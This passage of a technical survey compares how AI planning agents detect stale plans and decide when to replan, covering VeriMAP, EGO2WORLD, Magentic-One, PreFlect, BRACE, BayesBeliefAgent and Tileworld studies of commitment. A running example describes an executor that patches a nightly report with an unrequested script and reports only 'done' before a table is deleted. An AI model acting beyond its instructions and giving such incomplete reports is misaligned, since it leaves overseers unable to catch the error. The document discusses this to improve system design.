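In *Rationale-Based Monitoring for Planning in Dynamic Environments* (1998), Veloso, Pollack and Cox had the planner record the reasons for its choices, including facts that had led it to reject an alternative. If one of those facts changes, the rejected alternative may now be the better choice. For example, a planner that had rejected a valve supplier for being out of stock would monitor whether that supplier restocks.

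Borrajo and Veloso look for opportunities in the plan's causal links instead. In their example, a robot has to collect two objects from different rooms. For each object, it plans to move to the room, prepare the object and grasp it, which makes six actions in total. After the first move, another agent hands the robot the second object. The monitor detects that "the robot is holding the second object" is already true, so the step that would make it true is unnecessary. The monitor removes that step, then the preparation for it, then the move to the second room, which reduces the remaining actions from five to two.

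Borrajo and Veloso compared their method with replanning whenever the world differed from what the robot expected. Their method was faster, but the robots sometimes took more actions. On one of the largest room problems, they took 110 actions, compared with 103 with full replanning. The room problems also made replanning look slow, because the robot discovered five new objects after every action and only the replanning system had to deal with them.

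The method can shorten a plan but can't find a completely different one. The causal links of the valve purchase contain nothing about a fifth supplier, so a monitor that uses only those links wouldn't react to one.

### Checks written by a language model

Few language-model planners record preconditions, but some write checks. *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes VeriMAP, a system whose planner writes checks for each subtask along with the instructions. Some checks are short Python programs that test, for example, whether a result has the right format. Others are questions in plain English for another language model to answer. If a result fails any check, the executor tries again, up to three times by default. If it still fails, the planner sees what happened and writes a new plan.

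Xu and colleagues tested VeriMAP on mathematics, programming and question answering, with GPT-4.1 as the planner and the smaller GPT-4o-mini as the executor. They compared it with a similar system whose verifier was given only the subtask's instructions. On a set of hard programming problems, VeriMAP solved 40.5% and the other system solved 28.4%. Without replanning, VeriMAP's score fell to 31.1%, while the other system's stayed the same. VeriMAP's specific checks seem to have given the planner better information about what to change.

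The checks didn't always help. On questions that required combining several documents, VeriMAP and the system with the general verifier scored almost the same with GPT-4.1 as the planner. VeriMAP scored lower with Claude Sonnet 4, at 64.6% against 79.0%, and with o3, at 55.8% against 65.8%.

VeriMAP's checks test an executor's output, and in these benchmarks nothing outside the system changed during a task. A check for step 2 of the database move would probably test whether billing runs correctly on the new table. It does, so the step would pass. The planner could write a better check for the end of step 3, such as "a search of all scheduled jobs finds no reference to the old table", but it would first have to identify the assumption. The executors are unlikely to help, because VeriMAP doesn't show them the overall task.

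### Treating old observations as suspect

A system can also monitor how old its information is. *EGO2WORLD* (Cheng, Gong et al., 2026) builds a simulated kitchen from annotated cooking videos. The simulator hides the kitchen's true state, and the agent keeps its own record of what it believes, including where each belief came from, how confident it is, and the step at which it last observed what the belief describes.

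If the agent needs an object it hasn't seen for more than a set number of steps, it goes back to look before continuing with the plan. If the object isn't there, the agent lowers its confidence in the belief but doesn't delete it, since the object may be somewhere else in the kitchen.

An age limit on facts is easy to apply to any plan because it doesn't require a list of what might go wrong. But a single limit doesn't suit every fact. If a fact has a 5% chance of becoming false at each step, it is more likely false than true after 14 steps. If the chance is 0.1%, this takes nearly 700 steps. A limit short enough for seat availability on a flight would make an agent recheck the airport's address more often than necessary.

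In a later version of the study, Cheng and colleagues compared an agent that kept its beliefs for a whole episode with one that reset them for each small group of actions. Both used the Qwen-Plus model on the same 51 tasks. The agent that kept its beliefs asked to look at the kitchen 95 times, compared with 976 for the other agent, and the simulator accepted 45.9% of its actions, compared with 41.8%. The agent that kept its beliefs also used about 15% more tokens. Each agent completed 6 tasks.

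Memory therefore let the agent look much less often but didn't help it finish more tasks. The experiment doesn't show how much a rule for handling old observations would add, because it compared memory with no memory. The kitchen is also an easy test of such a rule, since only the agent's own actions change it. Where other people move things, an agent that looks a tenth as often would miss more changes.

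### The gap between checking and acting

Even a correct check can be out of date by the time the agent acts. Suppose an executor searches for programs that read the old table and finds none. Two minutes later, a colleague starts a new report that uses it. The executor then deletes the table, relying on its earlier search. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error.

The risk grows with the time between the check and the action. If a relevant change happens once a day on average, the chance of one is about 0.03% in 30 seconds and 15% in four hours. Language-model agents lengthen the gap because they generate text in between. It can grow further if one agent does the checking and another acts on its report much later.

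The most direct remedy is to check at the moment of action, inside the tool that carries it out. Before the kitchen simulator carries out an agent's action, it compares the action's preconditions with the true state of the kitchen. If they hold, it makes the change. Otherwise, it leaves the kitchen as it was and gives a reason, so the agent's mistaken beliefs don't lead to invalid actions. Many databases similarly refuse to delete a table if another object in the same database, such as a saved query, depends on it. They can't do this for a script on another server, where a nightly report might run.

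For information that people edit, a system can use version numbers, as Chen, Wang and Brinton's measure of staleness does. Each change to a record raises its version by one. But if the executor compares the planner's version of an order with the current one and then ships the order, the order can still change between the comparison and the shipment.

A conditional write closes this gap by combining the comparison and the change into one operation. The executor sends an instruction such as "mark this order as shipped, but only if it is still at version 3". If the customer has cancelled, the order is at version 4 and the store rejects the instruction. This works when the fact being checked and the action are in the same system, but it can't stop a courier who has already collected the parcel.

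Version numbers can also cause false alarms. When a customer corrects a phone number, the change creates a new version, but the plan to ship the order is still sound. Regression could show which fields the rest of the plan depends on, so that the system can ignore changes to the others.

Checking each action separately doesn't protect a sequence of actions either. In the later version of the kitchen simulator, if one action in a group fails, the earlier ones keep their effects. An agent might take the milk out of the refrigerator and then discover that there is no clean glass. In the database move, a conditional deletion could have saved the old table, but billing would already have been running on the new one.

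### Assumptions nobody wrote down

None of these methods would have detected the nightly report if nobody had recorded that a table must have no readers before it is deleted. Regression would have had no such condition to carry backward, and no version number would have changed. An age limit would have made the system recheck billing and the support tool, which were both fine.

Developers can reduce the problem by writing preconditions for types of action instead of for individual plans. A company can require a search for readers before any deletion without having foreseen a nightly report. It could also set preconditions for other actions that are hard to undo, such as payments and contracts. This helps less with the valve purchase, because the need for independent suppliers came from the reason for that particular purchase, and a general rule about contracts would probably not mention it.

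Asking a language model to list the assumptions behind its plan may also help, but the list may leave out whatever the model missed when it wrote the plan. When an unlisted assumption fails, the system still depends on the executor to report the unexpected result, even if the executor can't identify which assumption was wrong.

A trial can reveal programs that a list leaves out. Before deleting the old table, the company could rename it for a week. Any program that tried to read it that week would fail, and an engineer could restore the name in seconds. The nightly report would have failed on the first night, but the trial would probably have missed a report that runs once a quarter.

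## Which events should trigger replanning

A replanning trigger is the rule that determines when a system calls its planner again. Even after an executor reports a false assumption or a monitor finds one, the plan stays the same until something calls the planner. A trigger that fires too late leaves the system working on a stale plan, while one that fires too often wastes time and money and can interrupt work that was going well.

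| Trigger | Input it needs | What it misses | What sets it off needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|
| After every step | The result of each step | Changes in the middle of a long step, and findings that the result omits | Every step that goes as planned |
| At fixed intervals | A step counter or a clock | Anything that does its harm before the next interval ends | Every interval in which nothing relevant changed |
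| On failure | An error, a failed check or an exceeded step budget | Steps that succeed although the plan is stale | A brief fault that a retry would fix, or a check that doesn't recognize success |
| On stalled progress | A judgment of whether recent work has advanced the task | Steady progress on a plan that no longer makes sense | Slow but necessary work, such as reading a long document |
| On a contradicted assumption | Recorded assumptions, and a way to observe whether they hold | Assumptions that nobody recorded or can observe | Noisy observations, and changes that no remaining step depends on |
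| On an executor's request | An executor that can reach the planner and knows roughly what matters to the plan | Problems that the executor overlooks or works around | Questions that the executor could have settled itself |
| On a judge's verdict | A record of the work, and a model to assess it | Whatever the record leaves out | A judge that finds fault with a sound plan |

Replanning at fixed intervals is easy to implement because it needs only a step counter. *Learning When to Plan* (2025) includes a prompt that tells the model to review its observations and write a plan every *K* steps. *PreFlect* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) lists the settings of several research agents. Two update their plans every four steps, and a third, OAgents, reviews its plan after every step.

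A judge can be more selective. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes an orchestrator that assesses progress in every round and notes whether the plan needs to change. If so, it writes a new plan and asks the user to approve it. But a judge can also make a good plan worse. In one case from *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026), a critic model suggested a more efficient route, and the agent then skipped the required step of extracting numbers from text.

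### Why failure triggers come late

The most obvious time to replan is when a step fails, but a step can also succeed after its plan has become pointless. If a customer cancels an order, an agent can still find the item, have it packed and book a courier without an error. The first sign of trouble may come when the customer refuses the parcel. An agent that replans only after errors can therefore keep carrying out steps that nobody needs any more. Waiting for errors had the same weakness in the tests of PORCHESTRA.

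By the time something fails, the agent may be unable to get back on course. *PlanBench-XL* (2026), a test of long tasks with many tools, found that in most failed runs the agent gathered some useful evidence and then drifted away from every valid route to the answer. This drift made up 72.4% of the classified failures for GPT-5.4 and 71.3% for Gemini-3.5-Flash. A single unhelpful tool call could start it, and such a call may not return an error.

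One advantage of waiting to replan is that the planner has more information. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) reports that agents completed substantially more of their subgoals after one round of replanning, once they had explored the websites. This happened even though their new plans resembled human ones less, with perfect matches falling from 60.6% to 56.1% for plans in plain English. A late trigger can therefore still be useful if the agent has done nothing irreversible in the meantime.

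A failure trigger can also use a step budget, which lets it fire even when no error has occurred. Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, combine a language-model planner with a controller that learns by trial and error from rewards. The planner writes a list of subgoals, and a completion check decides when the controller moves on to the next one. The system calls the planner every *H* steps and whenever the check hasn't marked the current subgoal complete within *B* steps. The budget detects a stuck agent only after *B* steps, and it relies on the completion check being right.

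In a small pilot, the check for moving to the next subgoal failed in all three runs. The agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a grid world. The check recognized subgoals by wording such as "unlock the door", but the planner wrote subgoals such as "Move down to reach the wall". None of them matched, so the agent never advanced past the first subgoal of a plan.

The researchers had switched off the failure trigger for this pilot. The periodic trigger seems to have worked, since each run of 30,000 steps called the planner about 30 times with *H* set to 1,000. But the new plans didn't match the completion check either, and the remedy was a better check. The failure trigger would probably not have helped, because it would have treated every subgoal as a failure, even any the agent had completed, and the planner would have written more subgoals of the same kind.

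### Stall counters and requests to replan

Magentic-One, a Microsoft system from 2024, used an early method for noticing trouble without an error. Fourney, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Magentic-One*, describe an orchestrator that directs agents for browsing the web, reading files and writing code. In each round it answers five questions:

- Is the task complete?
- Is the team repeating itself?
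- Is it making progress?
- Which agent should act next?
- What should that agent do?

The orchestrator adds one to a stall counter if the team is repeating itself or has stopped making progress. When the counter exceeds 2, the orchestrator considers what went wrong, updates its list of facts and guesses, and revises the plan.

This allowance gives the agents a chance to recover from small errors, so a web page that loads on the second try doesn't trigger a new plan. The drawback is that the team must stall at least three times before it replans. A more serious weakness for stale plans is that the counter tracks whether the team is making progress, not whether its goal is still worth pursuing. In the valve purchase, four sub-agents returned four complete forms, which the counter would treat as progress.

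Replanning in Magentic-One can also lose information. All the agents clear their contexts after each change to the plan, which erases any finding that the orchestrator hasn't written into its list.

Stall counters are still in use. Microsoft (2026) published an example program in July that sets the limit at three stalls and allows two resets. Another example, in Microsoft's documentation, sets the limit at one stall and also lets a person send the plan back for revision, which makes the orchestrator replan.

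In PreFlect, a system built by Wang and colleagues, a single agent plans and acts, and it decides when to replan. It can call an operation named "re_plan" at any step. It is instructed to state only the difficulty it has met, without proposing a new strategy. The system then produces a new plan, and a separate reviewing agent checks it for common errors before work resumes.

In one example in the instructions, the agent must find the population of the capital of the country where Mount Everest is. Its search works, but shows that the mountain lies on the border between Nepal and China. The plan had assumed a single country, so the agent should request a new plan. A contradicted assumption can therefore prompt a request even when no step has failed, as long as the agent notices the contradiction.

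In case the agent never asks for a plan update, the system forces one at step 6 if the plan hasn't changed during the first six steps, and at step 12 if it hasn't changed during the next six. Runs last at most 20 steps.

With GPT-4.1, PreFlect solved 96 of the 165 web-research tasks in GAIA (58.18%), compared with 85 (51.52%) without replanning. Nine of the 11 extra tasks came from the easiest of the three levels, which is surprising, since longer tasks offer more opportunities for a plan to go wrong. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of updates that the agent requested from those that the system forced.

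An agent can also be late to request a new plan. In one task, the agent had to find the meaning of a symbol on a personal website that no longer existed. It spent 14 steps on fruitless searches and dead pages, then asked for a new plan and found the answer in a web archive. Under PreFlect's rules it must have updated its plan at least twice by then, so those updates presumably hadn't helped.

### Holding back repeated triggers

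A system that combines several triggers catches more problems but may replan constantly. *When Replanning Becomes the Bottleneck* (Liu, You and colleagues, 2026) studied simulated robots whose planner had to read a longer history at each call. In one navigation test, the robots completed every task, but 85.5% of planner calls missed a 2.5-second deadline.

Their controller, BRACE, accepts three kinds of signal: periodic ones, failures, and hazards such as a safety warning. A signal doesn't lead to a new plan automatically. BRACE calls the planner only if

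signal present, and Δ ≥ δ, and κ ≥ ω

where Δ is the number of steps since the last call to the planner and κ is the number since the plan last changed. The threshold δ sets a cooldown between calls. The threshold ω gives a new plan time to work before the system can replace it. Repeated failures can override both.

The share of missed deadlines fell to 4.7% when the system shortened the history before each call, so the drop is weak evidence about the gate itself.

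A cooldown can also block an important signal. Suppose the planner in the database move had just changed something else when the executor sent a message about the nightly report. If the system ignored the message because of a cooldown, the deletion could run before the cooldown ended. A safer gate would keep the signal until the cooldown ends and delay irreversible steps until the planner has processed it.

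### How BayesBeliefAgent notices a change

In *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination*, Goel, Ellendula and colleagues (2026) built an agent that replans when an assumption about its partner turns out to be wrong. The agent, BayesBeliefAgent, plays Burrito, a version of the cooking game Overcooked, with a partner it has never met and can't talk to. Each player works in skills, which are short jobs, such as preparing rice or washing plates, made up of several small moves.

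The agent tries to choose a skill that complements the partner's. If it starts washing plates because the partner is preparing rice, and the partner then switches to plates, both end up doing the same job, although neither has failed at it.

The agent can see the partner's moves but not the skill behind them, so it keeps a probability for each possible skill. The starting probabilities depend on how often the partner has completed each skill so far, with one added to every count so that none starts at zero. The agent then updates them with Bayes' rule:

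new probability of a skill ∝ old probability × chance of the observed moves if the partner were using that skill

The agent has no access to the partner's program, so it uses its own to estimate how likely the partner is to make each move. If it would probably walk to the sink when washing plates, it assumes the partner would too.

To detect a change, the agent calculates how probable the partner's recent moves are under the skill it currently thinks most likely. A probability below 0.04 counts as a contradiction. The agent has to run this test before it updates its estimate.

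Suppose it gives an 80% probability to rice and 20% to plates, and the partner then picks up a dirty plate. For simplicity, consider only this one move, and say it has a 2% chance if the partner is preparing rice and a 50% chance if it is washing plates. Since 2% is below the threshold, there is a contradiction. The update then raises the probability of plates to about 86%:

(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.02) ≈ 0.86

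If the agent ran the test after the update, it would compare the move with washing plates and find nothing unusual. It would have the right belief about the partner but see no reason to change its own work.

A contradiction interrupts the agent's current skill only if several other conditions hold:

- **Confidence:** The agent gave its old estimate a probability of at least 65%. A surprising move means little if the agent was mostly guessing.
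- **Stability:** The same skill has been the most likely one for three updates in a row, so the estimate isn't still changing.
- **Cooldown:** At least six steps have passed since the last interruption, so one change doesn't cause a series of new plans.

The agent must also be in the middle of a skill. Otherwise it is about to choose a new one anyway.

These conditions can also prevent replanning when a partner's behavior has really changed. If the behavior shifts gradually, confidence in the old estimate may drop below 65% before any contradiction occurs. The agent would then continue its current skill until it ended.

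### The belief-action gap

Goel and colleagues define the belief-action gap over the decision points at which an agent has correctly estimated which skill its partner is using. The gap is the fraction of these at which the agent still chooses or continues a skill that doesn't complement the partner's. The researchers used the recipes to write a fixed list of complementary skills beforehand.

ProAgent is similar to BayesBeliefAgent but doesn't interrupt a skill when its partner changes. On a kitchen layout called Open, BayesBeliefAgent and ProAgent were almost equally good at identifying the partner's skill, at 79% and 78%, but the gap was 20% for BayesBeliefAgent and 41% for ProAgent. On a second layout, Ring, the gap was 28% for BayesBeliefAgent and 38% for ProAgent.

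Another experiment more directly separated the effect of giving the planner new information from the effect of interrupting the agent. On Open, with partners who had preferences about plating and washing, the average reward was 1080 when the researchers did neither. It was 1190 when they gave the planner the estimate of the partner's skill but didn't use it to interrupt the agent, and 1405 when they hid the estimate from the planner and used it only to trigger interruptions. With both, it was 1533. These averages vary a lot between runs, but they fit the case of the cancelled orders, where having the new information wasn't enough either.

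### Four triggers compared

Goel and colleagues replaced the contradiction test with three other triggers, keeping the planner and its information the same. The first interrupted the agent every ten steps. The second interrupted it whenever the partner completed a skill or held a relevant item. The third asked a separate language model whether to replan. The partners were grouped by whether their preferences were about logistics (plating and washing), cooking, or fetching ingredients. Each cell shows the average reward, followed by the number of replans per episode.

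| Layout and partners | Contradiction | Every ten steps | Partner event | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, logistics | 1533 / 2.0 | 1490 / 43.0 | 1510 / 169.0 | 1480 / 119.0 |
| Open, cooking | 337 / 1.8 | 515 / 15.0 | 304 / 50.4 | 403 / 34.0 |
| Open, ingredients | 1420 / 3.0 | 1395 / 51.0 | 1370 / 115.0 | 1400 / 98.0 |
| Ring, logistics | 663 / 1.6 | 695 / 66.9 | 629 / 107.1 | 721 / 97.1 |
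| Ring, cooking | 231 / 7.5 | 218 / 76.3 | 202 / 87.5 | 201 / 110.6 |
| Ring, ingredients | 506 / 9.3 | 416 / 52.8 | 455 / 110.9 | 558 / 103.3 |

In the first row, the agent earned about as much reward with the contradiction test as with the others, but replanned only 2.0 times per episode, against 43, 169 and 119. The test's lead in reward is negligible, since the standard deviation was 410.

The reduction in planner calls is probably smaller than it appears from these figures. An episode lasts 2,400 steps and a skill times out after 30, so the planner has to choose a skill at least 80 times even if nothing interrupts the agent, and more often when skills finish early. The 2.0 replans must therefore be interruptions in addition to these routine calls.

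The contradiction test had the highest reward in only three of the nine settings. With cooking partners on Open, its reward was 337, compared with 515 for interrupting every ten steps. On a third layout, Forced Coordination, where the agents depend closely on each other, no trigger led to a reward above 19. Goel and colleagues attribute this partly to the planner, which often chose badly even when the trigger called it at the right time. Two agents trained specifically for the game beat BayesBeliefAgent in seven of the nine settings.

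They also compared the full agent with the version that never interrupted itself, treating Forced Coordination as a single setting. The full agent had a reliably smaller belief-action gap in five of the seven settings, but a reliably higher reward in only two, both on Open. An agent can coordinate better and still earn about the same reward if other weaknesses limit it.

The game suits this trigger unusually well because the partner's skills came from a fixed list and the agent could see every move. Office and software work seldom meets either condition. Nobody planning the valve purchase would have listed Alder buying Birch as a possible event, and an orchestrator often sees only a sub-agent's final summary. The partners were also programs, so the study doesn't show how the trigger would work with people, who may change their minds for reasons that aren't apparent from their next few moves.

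### Which triggers would have saved the table

In the database move, the executor on step 2 patched the nightly report with a script and returned "done". Step 4 then deleted the old table.

| Trigger | Would it have fired before step 4? |
|---|---|
| After every step | Yes, after steps 1, 2 and 3, but the planner would have seen only "done" each time. |
| At fixed intervals | Yes with an interval of two steps, though again the planner would have seen only "done". With an interval of four, it would have fired after the deletion. |
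| On failure | No. The first failure came that night, when the report tried to read the deleted table. |
| On stalled progress | No. Every step finished without delay. |
| On a contradicted assumption | Yes, during step 2, if the plan had recorded that only billing and the support tool read the old table, and something had compared this with what the executor found. |
| On an executor's request | No, because the executor solved the problem itself. It would have fired if the executor had asked. |
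| On a judge's verdict | Probably not if the judge read only the status messages. It might have if the judge read the full record of step 2 and questioned the extra script. |

The first two triggers could have called the planner in time, but this would not have saved the table because the planner would have had no reason to change the plan. Calling the planner after each step becomes useful if the executor must also report anything it found or changed that its instructions didn't cover. The planner would then have learned about both the nightly report and the script.

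The failure trigger would not have fired even without the executor's script, because the report would still have run and missing entries don't necessarily produce an error.

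## How often to reconsider a plan

An agent that replans after every surprise will seldom follow a stale plan for long, but it might spend most of its time planning. The opposite is commitment, where an agent keeps to its plan without reconsidering it. Some commitment is worthwhile, even though a committed agent will sometimes stick with the worse of two plans.

### Why an agent should keep to its plan

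The philosopher Michael Bratman developed the case for commitment in his 1987 book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*. Bratman, Israel and Pollack turned it into a design for an artificial agent in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (1988). They start from the fact that thinking takes time and the world can change in the meantime, so an agent that searches too long for the best action may find one that is no longer the best.

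A plan saves thinking because it settles some questions. Someone who plans to attend a meeting still has to work out how to get there on time, but she can ignore any option that would make her miss it and arrange the rest of her day on the assumption that she will be there. She loses these savings if she keeps asking herself whether to go.

Once an agent announces a plan, other people and programs also rely on it. Schut and Wooldridge note in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration* that in research on multi-agent systems, commitment usually means a pledge to take a certain course of action. In *Optimal Planning in a Dynamic World*, Thomas, Shimony and colleagues (2026) describe a railway system where each train treats the other trains' plans as moving obstacles and plans its own route around them. A delayed train switches routes and tells the others, which then adjust their backup plans.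 If trains changed routes every minute to save a few seconds, these adjustments might never end.

Agents can also reduce the need to reconsider by planning in less detail, because a less detailed plan depends on fewer assumptions. Bratman and colleagues give the example of someone who plans to buy a book but hasn't decided how to pay. If she spends all her cash at lunch, she can still buy it with a credit card, whereas a plan to pay cash would have failed. In the valve purchase, the news about Birch invalidated the plan "sign with Alder and Birch" but would not have invalidated "sign with two independent suppliers". The planner still has to choose the suppliers eventually, but it can do so when it has more information.

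### A filter for new options

An agent also needs a way to decide which events should make it reconsider its plan. In the design by Bratman and colleagues, when the world changes, the agent may notice a new option, which it puts through two tests at the same time.

The first test, the compatibility filter, checks whether the option fits the agent's existing plans. The agent considers options that fit and normally drops the rest without further thought. The second test, the filter override, checks for conditions that the designer considers important enough to reopen a plan. When an incompatible option meets one of these conditions, the agent compares it with the existing plan, which it may still decide to keep.

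The filter must use much less computation than full deliberation to be worthwhile, so Bratman and colleagues accept an imperfect one. A "leaky" filter lets through some options that conflict with the plan, and a "clogged" one blocks some that are compatible with it. A simple filter might check only whether two actions overlap in time and place.

"Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning" calls an agent cautious when it reconsiders its plan in response to an option incompatible with that plan, and bold when it doesn't. In the paper's example, Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment, arrives to fix a faulty display. She has brought a new picture tube and plans to replace the old one. The table shows six ways the visit could go.

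| What Rosie finds | Does Rosie reconsider? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has turned the contrast off | Yes | Turning it up is far cheaper than a new tube, so caution pays. |
| The old tube is repairable, and repair is slightly better | Yes | Rosie repairs it, but the decision takes more time than it is worth. Caution doesn't pay. |
| The old tube is repairable but likely to break again soon | Yes | Rosie replaces it as planned, so the deliberation was wasted. Caution doesn't pay. |
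| A spare tube that is worse than the new one | No | Rosie would have kept the plan anyway, so boldness pays. |
| A slightly better spare, and comparing the two would be quick | No | Rosie misses an easy improvement, so boldness doesn't pay. |
| A slightly better spare, but comparing the two would delay important work | No | The improvement wasn't worth the delay, so boldness pays. |

No filter could get all such cases right, because Rosie would have to know the result of deliberating before deciding whether to deliberate. A more sensitive filter misses fewer improvements but wastes more time. The designer can still set the filter's sensitivity according to what is at stake. For example, Rosie should usually reconsider replacing a tube if tubes are expensive and there is an alternative, but shouldn't stop to compare two tubes that are nearly the same.

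A filter should be judged by its average results, since even a good one will sometimes give a bad result. In a "two-tier" theory, a designer first judges general habits of reconsideration by their consequences, then judges a single decision by whether it followed a good habit. Bratman later conjectured that such a theory may suit the design of AI planners, although he preferred a more restricted theory for people.

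### Bold and cautious agents in the Tileworld

*Introducing the Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) presented a simulation for testing such strategies, and the first experiments with it tested a version of the filter. An agent on a grid scores points by pushing tiles into holes while avoiding obstacles. The objects appear and disappear at rates the researcher sets, so a hole can vanish while the agent is on its way there.

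This first version gave the agent very little to deliberate about, as Pollack later acknowledged in *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*. Filling holes was the only goal, and a hole was worth the same number of points however the agent filled it. This made the value of extra thinking hard to measure.

Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, simplified the Tileworld further and compared agents with different levels of commitment. In this line of research, "bold" and "cautious" describe an agent's fixed policy rather than its response to a single event. A bold agent finishes its plan before it reconsiders, while a cautious agent reconsiders at every opportunity. Their experiments showed that commitment can work as a strategy.

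Schut and Wooldridge extended this work and varied both the speed of the world and the cost of planning. Their grid measured 20 by 20 squares. The agent moved one square at a time in any direction, including diagonally, and scored 10 points for each hole it reached. They ran 25 trials of 15,000 time steps and varied two settings:

- **Dynamism:** how fast the world changes compared with the agent, from 1 to 80.
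- **Planning cost:** the number of time steps the agent needs to make a plan, which was 0, 1, 2 or 4.

They measured effectiveness as the agent's score divided by the score it could in principle have achieved.

When planning took no time, the bold agent did better in slow worlds, but the cautious agent did better once dynamism exceeded about 28. Holes lasted between 240 and 960 ticks. If these are ticks of the world's clock, an average hole at that speed lasted about 21 of the agent's moves, or roughly one trip across the grid. A bold agent therefore risked walking all the way to a hole that had already disappeared.

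The bold agent's lead in slow worlds is surprising, since free replanning shouldn't do any harm. Schut and Wooldridge appeal to the intuition that sticking with a plan is better when little is likely to change, but this doesn't explain why reconsidering would lower the score.

The cautious agent performed worst when planning was slow, because it made a new plan before every move. If each plan took 4 time steps, a trip of eight squares would take it about 40 time steps, while a bold agent that planned only once would arrive after 12.

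Pollack tested commitment in a richer version of the Tileworld. The agent had to refuel, could stockpile tiles, and scored more for filling a hole with tiles of the matching shape. She compared 14 levels of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 trials of 80,000 ticks for each combination. The most committed agent seldom reconsidered its plan before finishing it, while the least committed always stopped to consider any change it noticed.

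The most committed agent did better on average at every rate of change, and the difference was statistically significant at all 11 rates except the slowest and the fastest. Pollack explains this by two effects that both grow as the world changes faster. In a slow world, few new options appear and the agent has plenty of time to think about them, so commitment helps little. In a faster world, time spent thinking hurts the agent's performance more, so commitment helps more. But an agent in a very fast world completes only a small share of its tasks, so each missed opportunity also hurts its performance more, which cancels part of the benefit.

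Schut and Wooldridge found a speed of change at which the least committed agent did best, but Pollack did not. This may be because thinking took time in Pollack's experiments, whereas Schut and Wooldridge's cautious agent overtook the bold one when planning took no time. Pollack's committed agents could also override their filter for something important, while Schut and Wooldridge's bold agent ignored everything until its plan ended. Together, the studies suggest that an agent should be more committed when thinking takes a long time and less committed when the world changes quickly, provided that reconsidering takes little time.

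A wrong decision in the Tileworld loses the agent only time and points. No action there is like deleting a database table, so these results don't show how committed an agent should be to its plan when one bad step can do lasting harm.

### An agent that chooses when to reconsider

Schut and Wooldridge also built an adaptive agent, which decides before each move whether to reconsider. They treated deliberation as one more action that the agent could take, and had the agent take it only when its estimated value was higher than that of the next step in the plan. In the Tileworld, this came down to a simple comparison. The agent kept going if

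distance to its current hole < average distance to a square on the grid / estimated number of new holes since it last deliberated

Suppose the average distance is 10 squares and two holes have probably appeared. The agent then estimates that the nearest new hole may be about 5 squares away. It keeps going if its current hole is 4 squares away, but reconsiders if it is 7. The agent knows only how fast new holes tend to appear, not where or when.

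With a planning cost of 0, the adaptive agent beat the other two at every speed. When the planning cost was 4, it was about as effective as the bold agent but made far fewer moves. Schut and Wooldridge count this as a further advantage. That is fair if moves use fuel or money, but their measure of effectiveness didn't include either.

The comparison depends on knowing how fast the world changes. The researchers gave the agent this rate in advance, and it stayed the same throughout each run. An agent new to a task would usually have to guess the rate, just as it would have to guess the failure probabilities in Boutilier's model.

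### How long to wait between checks

An agent with a rough estimate of how often its plan's assumptions fail can use it to decide how often to check the plan. The following rule is an illustration, not a result from any of these studies. Suppose each check carries a penalty of *c*, the plan's assumptions fail at a rate of λ per step, and each step on a stale plan carries a penalty of ℓ. The agent checks every *T* steps and corrects the plan if it finds a problem.

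Checking costs *c*/*T* per step. In each interval, the chance that an assumption fails is about λ*T*. As with an orchestrator that can respond only when a run ends, the average delay is half the interval, or *T*/2 stale steps. This adds an expected loss of λ*T* × ℓ × *T*/2 per interval, or λℓ*T*/2 per step. The total is

cost per step ≈ *c*/*T* + λℓ*T*/2

A longer interval lowers the first term and raises the second. Setting the derivative, −*c*/*T*² + λℓ/2, to zero gives the interval with the lowest cost:

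*T* = √(2*c*/(λℓ))

With *c* = 1, λ = 0.02 and ℓ = 1, the best interval is 10 steps. If the world changes four times as fast, so that λ = 0.08, the best interval falls to 5 steps. It halves rather than falling to a quarter because it is proportional to 1/√λ.

A rough estimate of the best interval is usually good enough. In the first example, the total cost per step is 0.2 when the agent checks every 10 steps and 0.25 when it checks every 5 or every 20, so an interval that is wrong by a factor of two raises the cost by only 25%.

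The cost *c* should cover everything reconsideration takes, including any disruption to teammates. The formula then recommends longer intervals when planning takes longer, but the adaptive agent in the Tileworld reconsidered sooner. Schut and Wooldridge explain that more can change while an agent makes a slow plan, so replanning early is more attractive. This effect is real, but the formula leaves it out. Their comparison of distances omits the cost of planning, so it could reflect only the reason to reconsider sooner. A better rule would account for both the cost of planning and the changes that can happen during it.

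The formula is also accurate only when λ*T* is small, because it allows for at most one failed assumption between checks. It overstates the loss from stale steps by about 7% in the first example, where λ*T* is 0.2, and by about 14% in the faster world, where λ*T* is 0.4.

If assumptions fail much faster than this, regular checks may not be worthwhile. A corrected plan lasts an average of 1/λ steps, so correcting it saves at most ℓ/λ. When a check uses more than that, the agent would do better with a less demanding check or a plan that depends on fewer assumptions.

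Checks must be reliable, too. If each check has an independent 50% chance of detecting a problem, the average delay rises from *T*/2 to 3*T*/2, and the best interval in the first example falls from 10 steps to about 6. More frequent checks don't help if they all miss the same problem. In the database move, an agent that searched only the configuration files would have missed the nightly report every time.

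Finally, the formula assumes that every stale step does the same amount of harm. The database move had only four steps, so an agent that checked every 10 steps would have deleted the table before its first check. An agent therefore needs to check the plan just before any irreversible step, however recently it last checked.

### When planning takes longer than the plan lasts

Frequent replanning can also stop an agent from starting. Suppose a plan takes 30 seconds to make, and changes that would invalidate it happen at random about once a minute. The plan has a 61% chance of being valid when it is ready. If such changes happen every 10 seconds on average, the chance falls to 5%. An agent that waited for a valid plan would then need about 20 attempts, or 10 minutes of planning, before it took its first step.

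Thomas and colleagues measured how often a plan expired before it was ready. They simulated agents finding their way across three maps where squares became unsafe and then safe again at random times. The planner knew these times in advance, but each plan was valid only if the agent left soon enough. They compared how long the planner took with how long its plan remained valid.

The planner was fast enough on most problems. But on two of the maps, about one plan in nine expired before the planner had finished computing it, even though planning took only milliseconds. The agent then has to start planning again, and if this keeps happening, it replans forever and never leaves the starting point.

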